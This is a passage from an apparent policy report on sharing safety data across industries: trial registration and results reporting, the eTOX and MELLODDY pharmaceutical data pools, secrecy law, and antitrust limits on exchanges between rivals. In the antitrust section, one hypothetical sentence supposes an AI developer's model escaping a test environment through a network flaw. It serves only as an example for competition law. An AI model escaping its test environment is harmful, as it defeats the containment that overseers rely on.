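The timing of the rule mattered as much as the penalty, because a company must decide whether to register before it knows whether the drug works. Suppose a trial has an even chance of success. Publishing a success would bring the company $100m, and a publicly known failure would cost it $20m. Registering also reveals its plans to rivals, which costs it $5m. On average, registering is worth $35m (half of $100m, less half of $20m, less $5m). If the company doesn't register, it cannot publish a success and gains nothing. If it registers and the trial fails, it would have been better off not registering, but the record is already public.

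The rule has less effect on trials a company never expects to publish, such as early studies meant only to guide its own research.

Sponsors objected that registration would destroy their competitive edge by letting rivals see their research plans. The editors answered that greater public confidence in research would make up for that loss. Companies may have cared more that the rule applied to all of them equally, so each could also read its rivals' plans. Acting together protected the journals in a similar way, because a single journal that imposed the rule might have lost its best papers to the others.

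### What rivals can see

*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) lists the 20 items that the editors' rule requires in a registration record. They include the sponsor and sources of funding, the drug, the condition, who may take part, the planned number of patients and start date, and the main outcome and when researchers will measure it. The record contains no data on individual patients. The editors did not require results either, though US law later required companies to post them for many trials.

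Anyone can search the registry for free, whereas INPO and ASIAS restrict their data mostly to members. In the earlier formula, *x* is 0 because a company that registers nothing can still read every rival's entries. Companies register trials anyway because the journals require it for publication.

A company can also use a rival's registration record, which lists the planned start date and number of patients, to estimate how close the rival is to seeking approval. Some companies argued that registering exploratory trials, and naming the drug and main outcome in advance, would expose proprietary information. As a compromise, the editors at first exempted phase 1 trials, which mainly test a drug's toxicity and how the body handles it, and decided case by case on other early research. In 2007 they extended the rule to phase 1 trials that began enrolling in July 2008 or later, partly because such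 trials can reveal safety problems.

Companies also protected themselves by leaving parts of the form blank. The editors required companies to name a main outcome, but the registry did not. Between May and October 2005, Pfizer named a main outcome in 221 of its 224 new records, Novartis in 8 of 239, and Hoffmann-La Roche in none of 13.

### Heart trials before and after

If registration stops researchers from reporting only the most flattering results, fewer trials should report success. Kaplan and Irvin tested this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers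 had registered all 25 later trials before publication but none of the 30 earlier ones.

Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the data, these trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

The dates weaken the case for registration, however. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when the registry opened, so their teams could not have registered them beforehand. Thirteen were published before 2005, when the editors' rule took effect. Registration partway through a trial restricts researchers less, because some may already have seen part of the data.

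Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- **Tougher comparisons.** A drug has a harder time beating an effective treatment than a placebo. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- **Industry influence.** Companies helped to fund, or supplied drugs for, 23 of the 25 later trials. Their influence would be expected to produce more successes, not fewer.
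- **Better ordinary care.** Heart patients now receive better treatment outside the trial, which leaves less for a new drug to improve. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out.
- **More supervision.** The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials but in few of the earlier ones, and it may have chosen to test treatments whose value was more uncertain.

A change in what the trials measured accounts for little of the drop. In their list, ten of the 17 successful early trials measured something like weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can change without preventing a heart attack. Later trials mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes. But among trials that counted such events, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

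Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. The institute's trials are publicly funded, and it published nearly all of its large ones even before registration became common. So the comparison provides little evidence about whether registration stops a company from hiding a whole trial.

### Switching the outcome

A company that has registered a trial can still make a failed trial look successful. In outcome switching, researchers who find no benefit on the main outcome present a different one as if it had been the main one from the start. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one measure, a trial that records 20 unrelated measures has about a 40% chance that at least one will favour the drug. Real measures are usually related, which lowers that chance.

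*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including Turner's original 74. The FDA had judged 52 of them negative or questionable, and journals published 25 of these. Ten of the 25 were presented as successes because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. The researchers could not have detected this without the FDA's reviews.

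A public registry lets any reader make the same check, but only if the record is precise. In 2005, the ten largest drug companies had 657 entries that named a main outcome. Of these, 31% gave both a specific measure and a time, such as deaths from any cause at 30 days. Another 17% were as vague as "clinical response", which would fit almost any measure the authors later chose. Sponsors could also edit their records at any time.

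Reporting of antidepressant trials has nevertheless improved. Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of them not positive, and journals reported 7 of these accurately, compared with 4 of 37 for the older drugs. Six of the other eight were never published, and none of those six had a registry number. All 22 trials with one were published in some form. The unregistered trials may have been older, and Turner and colleagues think that lawsuits and publicity might have brought much of the improvement without new rules.

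Two registered trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) show how much room registration still left for selective reporting. Each trial failed on its main outcome. The company published them only as a combined analysis, which reported a significant benefit but used a different statistical method to account for patients who had dropped out. Turner and colleagues calculated that combining the trials without changing the method would not have produced a significant benefit. The paper's abstract did not mention the separate failures, which first appeared on the fifth page of the results.

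An editor who compared the paper with the registry could have asked why two trials had become one. But Turner and colleagues report that many journals that officially support the rule still publish trials registered late or not at all.

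## Publishing trial results under a legal duty

The editors' rule made drug companies announce their trials in advance, but not publish the results. The US Congress added that requirement in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Sponsors (the companies, universities and hospitals responsible for trials) must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not the results favour the product. The FDA can fine sponsors that don't, but apparently never has. In 2026 the FDA found no results for almost 30% of the trials it thought the law very likely covered.

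### What sponsors must post

The law covers trials in which researchers assign patients a product that the FDA regulates, such as a drug, vaccine or medical device. The trial must also have a link to the United States, such as a US site or a product made there. Phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices are exempt, as are studies in which researchers only observe patients. The registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, and the law did not cover most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

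These limits matter a great deal outside the United States. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, 1,468 trials still had no results in the registry more than 13 months after finishing. It counted only four of them as covered by the US law, though that count left out older trials.

The 2007 law was unclear about which trials it covered, and the government took until September 2016 to issue a detailed rule. Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency* reported that disappointing results would "no longer be able to languish unpublished". The rule took effect in January 2017 with clearer criteria. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* explains that it also extended the duty to publish results to products the FDA has not approved. This closed a large gap, because a drug that fails its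 trials usually never wins approval. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017.

Sponsors must post results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the final measurement of the main outcome from the last patient. Some trials follow patients for several more years, but the deadline for the main outcome stays the same.

The sponsor must report the results in standard tables that show how many patients took part, their age and sex, and the findings for every main and secondary outcome. Reporting every outcome makes it harder to present a secondary one as the main one. The sponsor must also list all deaths, all serious adverse events, and any other adverse event that affected at least 5% of participants. An adverse event is any harm a patient suffers during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. A journal article does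 not satisfy the law, partly because articles often leave out safety data.

For certain trials, sponsors can file a certificate that delays the deadline for reporting results by up to two years. They can also request a waiver, or an extension for good cause.

### From a first letter to a fine

Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, tested its nausea drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents. It entered results into the registry's system as recently as June 2022 but never finished submitting them. On 17 March 2026 the FDA sent the company a pre-notice of noncompliance, a letter that gives a sponsor 30 days to post its results or explain why it does not have to. The FDA then reviews the trial again.

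If the FDA concludes that the sponsor has broken the law, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor then has another 30 days to correct the violation. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex Pharma each received a notice in October.

The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for the violation and up to $10,000 more for each day it continues after those 30 days. Both amounts rise with inflation. The government can also seek an injunction, prosecute the sponsor or withhold grants.

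At the original rates, a sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year could owe about $3.4m. But the daily fines start only after the notice, however late the results already are, so a sponsor can wait for the FDA's notice, post its results within 30 days and risk no more than the first $10,000.

The FDA rarely goes beyond a pre-notice. It sent 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026 but only eight formal notices, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The first formal notice went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement listed all eight formal notices and no fines. Two of the notices had gone to individual doctors, one to a foundation and five to companies, none of which were among the largest drug makers.

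The FDA has never imposed a fine under the law, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, a 2026 article from the magazine Undark reprinted by The Good Men Project. The letters to Duchesnay and Addex brought the number of formal notices to at least ten.

On these numbers, a sponsor has little to fear. There were eight notices for the more than 3,000 trials that seemed to be missing results in 2026, or about one for every 375. At that rate, a sponsor that planned to ignore even a formal notice for a year would pay about $9,000 on average. In the previous section's invented example, a publicly known failure cost a company $20m.

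### How many trials have results

Most sponsors post their results anyway, though often late. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that sponsors had posted results on time for 13.4% of covered trials that finished between 2008 and 2012. By September 2019 the figure was 41% (1,722 of the 4,209 trials due), according to a count by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre cited in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*.

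These two figures suggest a large improvement, but they cover different groups of trials. Before the 2017 rule, it was harder to tell which trials the law covered, and researchers had to infer this from the public record. The registry's staff know which trials the law covers but still do not publish that information.

The most recent figure comes from the FDA (2026), which found that 29.6% of trials that were highly likely to be covered and past their deadline had no results. Some of the other 70% may also have missed the deadline, because the FDA's figure counts only missing results as failures, while DeVito's also counts late ones. If sponsors posted results for 41 of 100 trials on time, posted 29 late and never posted the other 30, both figures would be about right.

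King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA also did not disclose what period its analysis covered, or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than devices. DeVito's team at Oxford, which runs a public tracker, puts the share of missing results lower, at around 20%. The team assumes that every sponsor with a certificate of delay has the full two extra years to report, which would reduce its count of missing results.

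### Companies and universities

Drug companies post trial results more reliably than universities, even though they have the clearest motive to hide a failed trial. Anderson's and DeVito's teams both found that industry-funded trials did better on reporting than government-funded ones. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh writes that more recent research found large companies generally did better than academic medical centres.

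Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, attributes the difference to staff. Large companies typically have regulatory departments that can track deadlines. At a university, the duty may fall to the doctor who led the trial, who may since have changed laboratories or lost interest in a small study with an unexciting result. *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of US academic organisations, recommends written policies, funding to carry them out, and consequences for researchers who do not report.

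When the FDA announced its findings, its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". But Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think companies deliberately hide results in a limited number of cases. In their experience, sponsors usually miss deadlines because staff leave, nobody knows whose job it is to report, or the original sponsor no longer exists.

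The record of universities supports Wicks and Clissold, since a university has no share price to protect. But it does not settle the matter for companies, because one with a high overall posting rate could still be withholding the few results that would hurt it most, and the rate would not show that. Nearly all the antidepressant trials missing from the journals were ones that the FDA had not judged positive. Jennifer Miller, a Yale ethicist whose scorecard ranks drug companies on their openness, told Undark that transparency might be getting worse.

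### Reminders by email

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 registered trials, some of them publicly funded. Some sponsors had never submitted results, and others may have submitted them without completing the registry's quality checks. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and were not formal notices, but the FDA warned that it could take further action.

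The agency told Undark that it had never emailed particular sponsors on this scale. It had used automated messages to reach as many sponsors as possible with the staff it had, because a formal case requires someone to review each trial. The number of sponsors and researchers it contacted in one day was about nine times the number of pre-notices it had sent in 13 years.

DeVito welcomed the messages as what he had been asking for, but worried that they might be a one-off. Till Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED, expected them to get hundreds of missing results made public. It is not yet clear how many sponsors responded, and the FDA did not answer Undark's questions about whether it would send more messages. Makary had left the agency by June, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*. Duchesnay received a formal notice in October, but its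 pre-notice came 13 days before the messages, so the formal notice is not evidence that they led to tougher enforcement.

Bruckner's optimism comes from experience in Europe. The European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, began emailing researchers whose results were missing from its public database, although it had no legal power to make them report. Reporting rates rose substantially, even for very old trials, and rose most in countries where national regulators also sent reminders, according to Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*. This fits the view that many sponsors forget to report, since an email with no penalty would be unlikely to persuade a company that was hiding a failure.

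EU law now sets its own deadline for posting results in a newer registry, generally a year after the trial ends. But sponsors post only 48% of results on time, according to Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026). Bruckner found a similar figure, about half, in a study that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Europe's earlier success with reminders did not make on-time reporting routine. The European agency has since begun enforcement measures, which campaigners called unexpectedly swift, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

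### Outsiders who keep count

Because the FDA does not publicly track compliance, researchers at Oxford built a website that does. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that software uses the registry's data to work out which trials the law covers and flags those with overdue results, after allowing an extra 30 days for the registry to process them. Anyone can look up a trial or see how a university or company ranks against others.

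The site also calculates the fines that the FDA could have collected, at $11,569 a day per trial. The total has passed $120bn, on the assumption that the FDA notified every sponsor the day after its deadline. The FDA almost never did this, and sponsors did not owe the money.

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, has used the tracker to put pressure on sponsors with poor records by contacting them directly. Compliance among 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). Several improved considerably, while others stayed the same or got worse. There was no comparison group, so even the small average gain might have happened without the campaign.

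Campaigners may have had more influence on the FDA. UAEM petitioned the agency to publish its pre-notices, a request the FDA (2024) discussed in its reply. In 2026 an FDA spokesperson said the agency publishes them, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. Publishing a pre-notice gives it some force even if no fine follows, because investors and patients can read it.

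### Why the editors had an easier task

Companies brought their trials to journal editors, but the FDA has to find missing results itself. It must then establish that the law covers the trial and write to the sponsor twice, waiting 30 days each time, before it can start charging daily fines. The agency doesn't have enough staff to do this thousands of times, so it has little chance of convincing sponsors that it will fine them.

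But journal editors have no power over a failed trial that a company would rather not publish. Only a legal duty covers such a trial, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to notice that the FDA does not impose fines.

Universities are easier to put pressure on because they regularly apply for public money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted its own reporting rules for the trials it funds alongside the 2016 rule. Reporting improved after 2017, particularly in NIH-funded trials, according to Tidmarsh. This would be consistent with researchers fearing for their next grant, although NIH-funded trials had also started from a lower level. The threat to grants may be weaker than it looks, because UAEM's *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States* accuses both the NIH and the FDA of failing to enforce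 the reporting laws.

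## Drug companies exchanging toxicology data

Trial registries cover drugs that companies already give to people. Before that, companies test each compound on animals to learn which organs it damages and what dose might be safe for a first human trial. Many compounds fail, and the results rarely leave the company. But between 2010 and 2016, 13 drug companies put thousands of their animal studies into a shared database through the European project eTOX. In a later project, MELLODDY, ten companies trained a shared prediction model without showing one another their data.

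Before eTOX, a company developing a compound had little chance of learning that a similar one had already damaged the livers of a competitor's rats. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons. The competitor might still be working on related compounds and not want to reveal their chemistry. Journals had little interest in publishing routine toxicology reports. Most of the reports were also on paper or in scanned files, which even the companies' own staff could hardly search.

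### How a report entered the eTOX database

The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry's European federation, sponsored eTOX, which received €18.7m in total funding over seven years. The companies included AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK, Novartis, Pfizer and Roche. Academic groups and small firms helped build the database and its software.

The companies sent their data to an intermediary, Lhasa Limited, a non-profit in Leeds. The project called Lhasa its "honest broker", the same phrase Reynard used for NASA's role in aviation. According to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, Lhasa had already brokered exchanges on narrower subjects, including excipients (the inactive ingredients in a medicine) and impurities from drug manufacturing.

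*The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes how a company's report entered the shared database. The company first had to clear it for release. Its staff or a contractor then copied out the findings, and the company checked them and sent them to Lhasa. Confidential information went in a separate file, which Lhasa stored in a separate database. Specialists then translated each company's vocabulary into common terms, because pathologists often described the same damage in different words. They eventually matched 105,000 phrases to 7,300 standard terms (Sanz, Pognan and colleagues, *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment*).

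Each company decided how much its rivals could see by sorting its data into four classes:

| Class | What other members could see |
|---|---|
| Public | Everything, and outsiders could ask for it too |
| Non-confidential | The compound's chemical structure and its toxic effects |
| Confidential | The toxic effects, but not the structure or how the drug works |
| Private | Nothing |

If a compound was confidential, a rival could read, for example, that it had damaged dogs' kidneys at a certain dose, but not what it was. In August 2014, 37% of the compounds were confidential. By the end of the project, companies had disclosed the structures of 75%. Researchers who built the project's prediction models could use the confidential structures only if they signed a secrecy agreement with the owner.

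A search can also reveal a company's plans, since a company that keeps looking up one type of molecule is probably developing one. The project therefore designed its software so that each company could install it on its own network, where nobody else would see the searches.

### What a toxicologist could learn

By December 2016 the database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds. More than half of the studies were in rats and most of the rest in dogs, and about three quarters lasted four weeks or less.

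Toxicologists mainly used the database for read-across, which means predicting what a compound will do from the effects of similar ones. They could also test whether a suspect part of a molecule was causing harm. Of 1,854 compounds in the four-week rat studies, 965 (52%) affected the liver. If 30 compounds shared a chemical group and 27 of them (90%) affected the liver, the group would probably be the cause, and chemists could replace it and keep the rest of the molecule.

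The database could also help explain why a compound did harm. Most drugs work by acting on a target in the body, usually a protein. If several companies' molecules act on the same target and all damage the same organ, the target is probably responsible, and redesigning the molecule may not help. One member found that for more than 15% of the compounds in the database, other companies had already worked on the same target.

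Building models that predict harm was harder. In 2014 the project's software offered 74 models, but none of them used the companies' reports. Toxicologists had written those reports to judge one compound at a time, so the doses, species and lengths of study varied too much for direct comparison. By the end there were nearly 200 models, but only 12 predicted organ damage in live animals. Sanz and colleagues write that companies use the system daily in early safety assessment, but don't estimate how many harmful compounds it helped them drop.

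### Late and uneven contributions

At the end of 2012, almost three years into the eTOX project, only half of the companies had contributed their first reports. The consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) attributes delays to slow legal clearance and to letting each company decide what was confidential. It recommends that future projects agree early how much data members will share with one another. It also notes that some companies contributed less than they should have.

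eTOX did little to prevent free riding among its members. It kept most of its data from outsiders, but a member could read everything in the shared classes however little it had put in. When the grant ended, the consortium planned to charge new customers for access and to count any data they contributed when setting the fee. This would have given them a financial reason to share.

Sanz and colleagues write that contracts, technical safeguards, trust built by working together, and a snowball effect all helped overcome the companies' reluctance. Two of the 13 companies, Sanofi and Servier, joined after the project had begun. This fits the earlier payoff model, in which a pool becomes more attractive as it gains members.

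Outsiders received very little of the data. In 2014, researchers who wanted it had to apply, and the company that owned it made the final decision. The consortium later planned a free public sample of 96 studies of 58 compounds, about 1% of the studies. A doctor can look up almost any large drug trial in a public registry, but not most of the animal studies in eTOX.

### Training one model on ten companies' data

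MELLODDY ran from 2019 to 2022 and used a different kind of data, the results of laboratory experiments called assays. Companies run assays on millions of molecules to measure, for example, whether a molecule blocks a certain protein. Patents do not yet protect most of these results, so companies treat them as trade secrets. No company was willing to give its results to another, according to Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*.

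The companies instead used federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. In MELLODDY this worked as follows:

1. Each company prepared its data in-house, using a common manual and common software. The software turned every molecule into a fingerprint, a long list of yes-or-no entries for the chemical features it contains. The company removed the names of its assays and their targets.
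2. It stored the result in its own cloud account, which the data never left.
3. Each company ran a copy of a neural network that had two parts. The lower part, or trunk, was the same for everyone and turned a fingerprint into a general description of the molecule. The upper part, or head, turned this description into predictions for that company's own assays.
4. Each company ran a small batch of its data through the network and calculated how to adjust it to make its predictions more accurate. It changed its head privately.
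5. It encrypted its adjustments to the trunk and sent them to a central server. The server added up all ten companies' adjustments and returned the total.
6. The companies decrypted the total, updated their trunks and started again with the next batch. They typically went through all their data about 20 times.

Each company ended up with a trunk that had learned from all ten companies' molecules and a head that only it possessed.

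The companies needed encryption because an attacker could tell from one company's adjustments alone, with more than 90% accuracy, whether that company had used a particular compound in training.

An invented example shows how the encryption hides them. Companies A, B and C want to add adjustments of 2, 5 and −1. A and B agree on a random number, 10, which A adds to its adjustment and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 7, and B and C with 4. The server receives 19, −1 and −12, which don't reveal any company's adjustment but add up to the correct total, 6. In MELLODDY all the companies also added another number, kept secret from the server, so the server could not read the total either.

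A participant could still work out from the total that somebody had used a certain compound, but not who. If one company then left, the others could identify its compounds by comparing the totals before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal remedy of letting companies join or leave only in groups.

### How much the shared model helped

All ten companies got better predictions from the shared model than from their own. It was typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive in an assay, and 2% better at estimating how active they were.

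These percentages measure how much of the gap to a perfect score the model closed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 on classification, and calls the improvements modest. For a company that started at 0.70, closing 4% of the 0.30 gap would have raised its score to only 0.712.

The range of molecules for which the model could make confident predictions grew by about 10%. *Paper comment* (2023), an admiring blog post by a former student of the project's leader, points out that most of the added confident predictions were of inactivity. In a search for new drugs, a prediction of inactivity only rules a molecule out, but in a safety test it is a favorable result.

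The project's main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports markedly higher gains for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. This may be because companies run similar safety tests whatever disease they target, which makes their results more useful to each other. If so, sharing helped most with the information that gave rivals the least advantage.

Companies with a lot of data also benefited, according to *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, though they might have expected to give more than they received. Free riding would still be hard to detect, because the encryption that hides each company's adjustments to the model also hides how much those adjustments improve it. The companies therefore could not simply reward the most useful contributor or exclude one whose data added nothing.

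### Which data the companies kept back

In eTOX, companies shared reports from their archives, most of them old. Only about a fifth of the compounds were drugs approved in the United States, and many of the others had failed. The database gave the target for 44% of the compounds and the disease a compound was meant to treat for only 16%, although some of the older reports may have left these out. In MELLODDY, by contrast, the companies used "the better part" of their accumulated discovery data, according to CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, the European Union's record of the project. They could do so because no rival would see the data.

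AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK took part in both projects. They were willing to show rivals their old toxicity reports, but they used their wider discovery data only in a system that kept it hidden from the other companies.

In drug development, safety data is harder to separate from data about a company's progress than it is in aviation. A pilot's report of a confusing runway approach is still useful without the airline's name. But if a company removes the compound's chemical structure from a toxicity report, chemists elsewhere learn only that something damaged a dog's kidneys and can't tell whether their own compound resembles it. Including the structure shows rivals what the company has been working on.

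Sharing toxicology data gets easier with time, because the structure of a compound abandoned ten years ago usually reveals little about a company's current plans, while data on its kidney effects are as useful as ever. But companies masked a quarter of the structures in eTOX, which suggests that some old compounds remained sensitive. Waiting may also delay a warning until it is too late for a rival that is testing a similar compound.

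MELLODDY's method lets companies use recent data but gives them less detail. A chemist learns that a molecule will probably fail a safety test. She doesn't receive a rival's study, so she can't see which organ failed first or at what dose.

### Exchanges in 2025 and 2026

eTRANSAFE, a successor to eTOX, added information on safety in patients. Its members shared more than 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, a paper from November 2025. They also explored pooling the raw toxicity data that companies use to train their own models. It is unclear whether companies still add reports to either database.

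MELLODDY's members expected to launch their platform as a paid service in 2023, but it is not clear that they did. Federated learning has continued. In April 2026, *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* described two active programmes, both of which train models for developing drugs rather than circulate toxicology reports. In one, called FAITE, five companies, including Amgen, are running a pilot to test whether the method works for biologic drugs, such as antibodies.

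The other programme, TuneLab, belongs to the drug company Eli Lilly. Other companies can use some of Lilly's models if they let Lilly train the models on their data, which discourages free riding. Federated learning allows this training without the companies having to show their data to Lilly, a competitor.

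## Secrecy protections and competition law

Almost three years into eTOX, half of the drug companies had still not contributed a report, partly because their lawyers were slow to clear documents for release. Lawyers in that position usually worry that a report might reach the public or a courtroom, and that a judge might treat talks between rivals as collusion. US law partly protects nuclear operators and airlines against the first risk. The second is now the subject of a public dispute among AI companies, antitrust officials and four consumers who sued in September 2026.

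### The campaigners who wanted INPO's reports

INPO is a private body, so the public has no right to see its files. But it gave copies of its event reports to the NRC, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

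In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for INPO's reports, and the NRC refused. INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily, on condition that the NRC did not pass them on without INPO's consent.

At the time, judges used a test from a 1974 case about the finances of businesses in national parks. Information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or cause substantial competitive harm to whoever had supplied it. INPO's information fit this test poorly because the NRC could have ordered plants to hand it over if they stopped volunteering it, and INPO's members hardly competed with one another.

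In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept the old test for information that the government requires, but adopted a test that is easier to meet for information that people volunteer. An agency can withhold volunteered information if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not publish its reports, so the NRC could keep them secret. The judges split seven to four. Responding to the objection that an agency could now help an industry keep secrets by letting it volunteer information the agency could have demanded, the majority said that nothing in the Freedom of Information Act obliges an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

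The Supreme Court changed the test for required information as well in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received in food stamps. Six justices dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm and ruled that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. They left open whether information could qualify without that assurance. The other three, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the dissent in *Critical Mass*, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

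A company can therefore give a regulator its safety reports with less risk of disclosure than in 1992, even when the regulator requires them. Some doubt remains because a 2016 amendment to the Act lets agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm from releasing it, and judges have disagreed about how much this adds to Exemption 4.

### Protection for aviation data

Congress gave aviation a more specific guarantee. A 1996 law bars the FAA from disclosing volunteered safety information if doing so would discourage people from providing it, as long as secrecy is consistent with the agency's own safety duties. Under its 2001 rules (14 CFR Part 193), the FAA formally designates which information it will protect, but may still release it to correct a hazard that nobody has fixed or for a criminal investigation. In 2012 Congress named the main programmes in the law, including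 ASAP, which collects employee reports, and FOQA, which collects recorder data, but let the FAA publish information from them without names.

These laws restrict the FAA but don't stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copies, and judges have differed on whether to protect pilots' reports. In 1997 a federal court in Florida gave limited protection to reports at American Airlines, which was facing lawsuits over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise such a privilege for Comair, whose jet had crashed on takeoff at Lexington in 2006.

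A pilot who files with NASA is better off. NASA keeps no record of her name, so it has none to give a court.

### The objection to secrecy

People who live near a reactor or fly past a badly placed helicopter route face the risks these reports describe, yet the law stops them from reading the warnings. Secrecy also keeps out researchers who might notice what the industry has missed. For instance, they could not examine the FAA's radar records before the collision over the Potomac.

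Defenders of secrecy argue that people would report less and write less candidly without it, and INPO says this about its own evaluations. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Pilots kept filing ASAP reports after the Kentucky ruling, so the risk of a court order alone does not seem to end a programme. Protection from discipline may matter more to pilots.

The case for secrecy is strongest when the public can get the same facts elsewhere. In the *Critical Mass* case, the NRC withheld INPO's analysis of events, but anyone could read the event reports plants had to file with the NRC. The case for secrecy is weakest for data that nobody volunteered, such as the FAA's radar records.

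### How judges treat exchanges between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust (competition) statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A few kinds, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that judges condemn them whatever their purpose. Judges assess most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

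Courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard makers who told one another their prices, the Supreme Court said that such exchanges can sometimes make a market more competitive. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data, the federal appeals court in New York said an exchange is more suspicious when the figures are current or future rather than old, for a named company rather than averaged, or private rather than also available to customers. An exchange is also more dangerous in a market with few sellers.

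Suppose an AI developer privately tells its rivals that one of its models escaped from a test environment last month through a flaw in the network settings, and describes the repair. Competition law would count it against the exchange that the message is private and names the company, and that the market has few sellers. But rivals cannot use the information to coordinate prices or release dates. They could do so if the developer added that its next model will finish training in June and that it would rather not release that model before September. The line between safety data and progress data is therefore close to the one that antitrust lawyers draw.

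Sending the information through an intermediary does not change this. Two federal appeals courts recently considered claims against pricing software that several competitors used. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both cases depended on whether the software pooled the competitors' non-public information. MITRE's role in ASIAS helps the airlines mainly because of what the shared data contains and what MITRE removes from it.

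Companies also can't use safety to justify an agreement not to compete. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with clients until the clients had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so a judge deciding whether an agreement harms competition can't consider whether competition is itself harmful.

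The ruling poses little danger to INPO or ASIAS, because utilities and airlines that exchange warnings can still set their own prices and output. It is a serious obstacle for AI companies that want to agree to slow down.

Judges have reason to be suspicious of safety arguments. In the early 1980s, a US fire-safety association considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Companies with an interest in steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed, a manufacturer of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law.

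### The guidance companies had, and lost

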